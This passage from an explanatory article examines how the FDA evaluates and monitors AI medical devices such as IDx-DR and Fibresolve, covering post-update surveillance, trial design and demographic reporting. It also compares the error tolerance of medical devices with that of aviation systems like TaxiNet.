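The FDA expects makers to track harm and accuracy after an update, including within patient subgroups, and asks whether they have criteria for reverting to an earlier version. According to *From Bench to Bedside*, draft FDA guidance from 2025 also discusses plans for detecting data drift, a gradual change in the inputs a model receives.

Reports of harm reveal a fall in sensitivity slowly, because a patient with missed retinopathy may notice nothing for years. A maker could instead pay for expert examinations of a random sample of patients with negative results. In the IDx-DR trial, 25 of the 581 patients with negative results had the disease, or 4.3 per cent. At that rate, a sample of 500 would contain about 22 missed cases. If the miss rate doubled, the number would rise to about 43, an increase that would be hard to overlook.

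### How good is the evidence for other devices?

IDx enrolled new patients, but the FDA doesn't require every maker to do so. The 300 cases used to test Fibresolve came from registries and completed clinical trials, which had collected them between 2005 and 2018, according to Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues. Reusing old cases is cheaper, but it can't show how well a device works with a clinic's current scanners and patients.

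Public summaries also often omit basic facts about the patients a device was tested on. Of the 168 devices from 2024, only 43.5 per cent had summaries that reported patients' sex, and 15.5 per cent had summaries that reported race or ethnicity. The FDA may have seen more than the summaries contain, but a hospital deciding whether a device suits its patients has to rely on what is public.

The usual defence is that the evidence required should match the risk. *A decade of review in global regulation and research* describes how the FDA sorts software by risk before choosing the route to approval. Software that only moves urgent scans up a radiologist's queue can do less harm than software that replaces the radiologist, so demanding the same trial for both would be wasteful.

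The risk also depends on what would happen without the device. In earlier studies cited by Abràmoff and colleagues, ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly found 33, 34 and 73 per cent of cases, judged by a comparable standard. If half of all patients attend and the specialist finds 73 per cent of cases among them, screening detects about 37 per cent of all cases. A device that finds 87 per cent and reaches 80 per cent of patients would detect about 70 per cent.

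This argument works well for IDx-DR, whose makers measured both kinds of error. It is weaker for a device with no prospective test, because nobody can match evidence to risk without knowing roughly how often the device is wrong. A doctor's review also lowers the risk only if the doctor notices the device's mistakes.

### Why such trials would not be enough for aircraft

Medical regulators can tolerate error rates that would be unacceptable in aviation, because a wrong answer seldom harms the patient immediately. A specialist examines the people whom IDx-DR wrongly refers, and many of those it misses will have another test before they lose any sight. An aircraft that follows wrong guidance on final approach may have only seconds to recover.

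The lower the tolerable error rate, the larger the trial must be. Even if IDx-DR had found all 198 cases in its trial, the result would have shown only that its miss rate was below about 1.5 per cent. Aviation's limit, even for minor failures, is one per thousand flight hours.

A wrong answer about one patient doesn't change the next patient's photograph, so 819 participants provide close to 819 independent results. TaxiNet's errors, by contrast, affected the images that followed. Eye doctors can also establish the right answer for each patient quickly and count the errors, while serious accidents are too rare to count before an aircraft enters service.

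These advantages come from the task the software performs, not from its use in medicine. The FDA's hypothetical ventilator software only recommends settings, which a healthcare provider then enters. If it controlled the ventilator itself, a bad setting could harm the patient before anyone reviewed it, and would alter the measurements used to choose the next setting. Outside medicine, Collins's cruise-level function resembles a screening test because a pilot reviews each suggestion.
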